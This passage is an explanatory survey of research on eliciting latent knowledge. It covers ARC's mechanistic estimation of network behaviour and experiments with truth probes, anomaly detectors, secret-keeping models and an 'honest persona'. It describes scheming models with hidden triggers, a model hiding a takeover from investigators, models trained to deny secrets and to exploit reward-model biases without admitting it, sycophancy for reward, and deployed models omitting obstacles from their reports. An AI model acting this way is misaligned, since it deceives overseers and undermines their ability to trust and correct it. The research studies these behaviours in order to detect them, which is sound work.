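He had doubts about both applications too. A scheming model could wait for a signal that its developers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. That signal would almost never occur among the inputs for which ARC estimates the risk, so even a correct estimate would be practically zero, just as for a harmless model. He also expected anomaly detection to raise constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used an unfamiliar drill.

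Hilton agreed that these difficulties were real and that the plan was daunting. He thought a formal framework that could explain neural networks would be useful for something even if the planned applications changed.

### Competing with random sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no way to tell whether its explanations were good enough. That year it adopted a standard, which it presented in *Competing with sampling* in November. Under this standard, an explanation should let an algorithm predict a network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs would.

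Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Running the model on random inputs until it caused a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who understood the model well enough to know that the three conditions were independent could instead measure each one separately, using about a million inputs per condition, or three million in all.

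An algorithm that uses structure in this way is a mechanistic estimator. It uses a network's weights to predict its average behaviour. It may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that the rest behave similarly. For example, suppose a network accepts 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs that someone checks. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose only argument gives an average of 0 corrects for the 100 known cases and outputs about 0.0001. Even if the network always returns 1, the estimator can't output 1 without an explanation of why.

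ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. For every network there should be one, not much longer than the network's own list of parameters, that allows a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling. If the sampler uses 1/ε² inputs, the estimator gets about the same computing time and must achieve

average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

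An explanation could satisfy this requirement simply by stating the answer. ARC therefore divides each input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average over the remainder in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe how the network works.

ARC argues that careful reasoning should always keep up with sampling, because an estimator that loses to sampling must have received an incomplete explanation. Suppose a circuit seems, on a first analysis, to output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If it is pure chance, the explanation might be that only the first 10 input bits affect the output, and the estimator can then check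 all 1,024 combinations of them. ARC's argument is an intuition rather than a proof, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet.

An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it. A second version of the principle therefore has an algorithm track the network's training and build up the explanation along the way, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase if it helps avoid a catastrophe.

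### Following the averages through a network

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

A simple example is a single neuron that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum also has mean 0 and variance 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron then replaces any negative sum with zero, an operation known as ReLU, so its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, requires about 3,400 inputs.

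Later layers are harder, because ReLU's outputs are not normally distributed and neurons that share inputs are correlated. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. In outline, the method goes like this:

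1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each set of weights, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each ReLU, estimate the new cumulants with a series, leaving out terms that are negligible in a wide network.
4. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulants as the estimated average outputs.

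Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, gives a better estimate. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

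The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as sampling 5,700 inputs. Sampling that many inputs would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

However, the algorithm relies on the network's weights being random, and random networks have learned nothing. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In these networks, high-order cumulants may be the largest, so leaving them out can make the estimate badly wrong.

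ARC has also extended its methods to random logic problems and other mathematical quantities, as its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### ARC's reply and its position in 2026

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano said ARC's new plan no longer requires allocating capacity for explanations. ARC had previously imagined finding a separate argument for each quantity, so it would have had to choose which quantities were worth explaining. It now wants one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network and built up during training. This explanation leaves out details with no structure behind them, and the estimator works those out if it gets more computing time.

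Christiano's reply also moves the line that Matolcsi couldn't find between facts ARC must explain and facts it can take as given. ARC had been prepared to take some facts about computation as given, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now wants to explain all such facts and take only facts about the data as given. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about the data, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. He concedes that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model. His reply makes the plan clearer but much more ambitious, because the plan now depends on explaining everything a network has learned.

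Anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer from June 2026, lists it as optional. The main plan is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Winer also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

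Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

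In the comments, he says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Explaining the networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny networks, one with only 432 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

A working estimator would still leave part of the SmartVault problem unsolved. Christiano would ask it how likely people would be to find something badly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can make sure investigators find nothing. To cover that case, the question has to be about what causes people's observations, such as whether the camera is filming a diamond or a screen placed in front of it. Christiano still believes explanations will help with this, but ARC has not spent much time on it recently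 because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

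## Experiments on language models, 2022 to 2026

While ARC worked on explanations, other researchers looked for ways to read what existing language models know. Many used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). A probe serves the same purpose as ARC's reporter, but usually answers only one kind of question, such as whether a statement is true.

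To score a method, experimenters have to know the answers to their questions, so they can only imitate ELK. How much a result bears on the real problem depends largely on whether a human simulator would have scored just as well.

### Contrast-consistent search

ARC's consistency penalty would have supplemented human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), assumes that whatever represents truth inside a model obeys simple logic, so that a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1. It works like this:

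1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

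If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
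|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. When Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, they used whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups scored higher.

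CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained information that CCS missed.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore seemed to represent some correct answers internally that it did not output. However, correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

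"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and its own work as empirical. It used questions that people can easily judge, such as whether a film review is positive. On such questions, a probe that detects what people believe would do as well as one that detects the truth.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any feature *h* that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe sets p₊ = *h* and p₋ = 1 − *h*, then

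loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

which is the lowest loss possible. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple probe could compute them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice.

One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting point, many perfectly identified which word had been added.

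In a second experiment, the prompt included a character called Alice, whose opinion was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles a human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

In a third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when a new text was about a company, but they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

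Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) relates this to step 3 of CCS, which subtracts the averages. This step removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, but the hard cases in ELK have no such labels. Adding more consistency conditions might not help either. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could examine each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expected many.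 ARC had similarly found, in theoretical work, that a reporter could pass consistency checks without being honest.

### Quirky models

To test whether probes can recover the truth from a model that gives wrong answers, researchers needed models that made predictable mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". For example, on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the Bob answer is "yes" for any city east of Greenwich, including Sydney. In the addition task, a sum counts as correct for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

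Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. As with ARC's two reporters, the training data didn't determine whether a probe would learn to detect the correct answer or to predict what the model was about to say, because the two differ only on Bob prompts.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers each probe closed:

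share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here the floor is the score of a probe trained to give the Bob answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of the Alice questions for training and the hardest quarter of the Bob questions for testing. The best probe, which learned from correct labels, scored 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions. Its inventors meant it to be trained on all the questions, but it then recovered only 15%, so its ability to learn from unlabelled questions was no advantage here.

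Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used in training. They could apply this rule without knowing the Bob answers.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find it. But the mistakes were deliberately introduced into models that could already answer many of the questions, and even the hard questions were within human knowledge. For example, anyone can look up which hemisphere a small town is in. A probe that detected what a well-informed person would say could have scored just as well, so the experiment does not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

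### Anomaly detectors

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' outputs on easy Alice questions and flagged any case whose outputs were unusual relative to those. The best detectors distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so the detectors might have been responding only to the name.

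Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each type of behaviour. They fitted the detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on 12 other names of each type. With more names, detection became easier only on modular addition, and it often became much harder on the other tasks. The table gives the highest AUROC any detector reached on some of the tasks.

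| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hemisphere | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

These figures overstate how well detection would work in practice, because a developer who didn't already know which cases were abnormal couldn't tell which detector was best. On the review task, the average detector scored 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama.

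Some of the failures do not count against the detectors. On the test questions about hemispheres, science and sentence implication, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two types of name, so there was nothing to detect. The population task was flawed because the answer was always "yes" for the easy Alice questions and never "yes" for the hard ones. The review task is a clearer failure, because the detectors mostly missed the Bob behaviour even though Llama had learned it.

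On average, the detectors did about as well when the Bob rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. A working mechanistic anomaly detector should show this pattern, but so would a detector that reacted only to the type of name.

Johnston and colleagues thought simple detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones. ARC had proposed using an explanation of the network's behaviour, but these detectors looked only for statistically unusual activations. The results therefore show the limits of a simpler substitute for ARC's idea, which remains untested.

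### Secrets that models deny

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. With quirky models, by contrast, anyone can look up the correct answer. One type of secret-keeping model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. A second follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

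Some techniques used only the model's input and output text, while others gave the auditor information from the model's activations. Information from the activations usually helped the auditor when the models were answering ordinary requests. The same kind of information from the models before their secret training generally did not help, so the useful information came from the secret they were trained on.

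When the auditor saw only replies to direct questions about the secret, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender using the best text-based techniques. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although combining techniques improved the results. Reading the activations helped with the instruction and the gender, but less than the best text-based techniques.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. Burns and colleagues had described a similar limitation of CCS, which works only if the model is actively evaluating whether a statement is true. This difficulty doesn't arise in ARC's problem, because the SmartVault's predictor has to use the fact about the diamond to make its forecast.

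The experiment is closer to ELK than the quirky models are in one respect. An observer learns nothing about the secret from a refusal, so a reporter that simulated an observer could only guess. But the secrets were ordinary words and facts chosen by the experimenters, so there was no ontology mismatch. Planting a secret can also make it artificially easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on a narrow set of conversations had biased the activations towards the secret, which made reading the activations look far more effective on the secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

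### A second personality that reviews the first

A probe gives only a score, but a model could also explain its own behaviour in words. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an "honest persona" to do this. The persona is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers a user, so training them can't affect its ordinary answers. The weights are then switched on, and the model reviews its answer and marks it "pass" or "fail".

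Dietz and colleagues recognised that the persona might learn to imitate an outside reviewer, because that would be the easiest strategy if someone could write the training reviews from the answers alone. They therefore used reviews by a separate AI that had extra information. They gave it one answer produced under neutral instructions and another under instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, and told it which was which.

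They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit fictional biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding irrelevant population figures whenever it mentioned a country. It was also trained never to admit this.

| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model, untreated | 0% | 100% | 50% |
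| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama shows how well a reviewer can do without knowing about the invented biases, so a simulation of an outside reviewer would have trouble reaching 96%. The persona did equally well when its training left out every topic related to the biases, and its reviews often described the bias it had exploited.

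However, the persona shares most of its weights with the misbehaving model, so it may recognise the biases in a finished answer without access to how the model produced it. That would still reveal latent knowledge, but it would not report the model's reasoning. In a separate test on the smaller Gemma model, Dietz and colleagues paired answers with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the persona had trained on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on another model's. They attribute 4.5 points of the larger drop to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to knowledge of Gemma's own reasoning, though they call this split approximate.

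The persona did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the model has no hidden knowledge to elicit, and even a perfectly honest reporter would miss the error.

LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026) also produce answers in words, but they use a decoder trained to interpret another model's activations. The decoder is similar to the reporter ARC described, and it could also turn out to be a human simulator.

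### Describing a better evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite ELK as a motivation in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, including how the evaluator is biased or easily persuaded, and does not involve reading the model's activations. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model will then use knowledge that the flawed feedback gave it no reason to express.

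In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on articles with progressive or conservative slants, then asked for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 49.8% of the results as even-handed after ordinary training and 64.8% after training with accurate descriptions of the slant. Mismatched descriptions gave no benefit. The model scored 82.0% before training on the slanted articles, so accurate descriptions prevented only about half of the decline.

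A second experiment rewarded the model Qwen2.5-7B for agreeing with users about one-digit sums. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing earned more points whenever *s* was above 1. Training prompts indicated how easily the evaluator could be persuaded. When the prompt later described an evaluator who couldn't be persuaded, the model accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without such descriptions. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, three of which did not reduce the model's tendency to agree.

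Harris and colleagues knew the right answers and had built the flaws into the training themselves. A human simulator could have scored perfectly on the sums, because any careful person can check them. In the SmartVault scenario, describing a better evaluator might only produce a more diligent human simulator. Developers would also struggle to describe errors in their feedback that they had never noticed.

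### Omissions in current models' reports

Models can also leave out important facts when nobody has trained them to keep a secret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This problem is much easier than ELK because a person can check whether a file is missing, but people already rely on these models for work they may not check.
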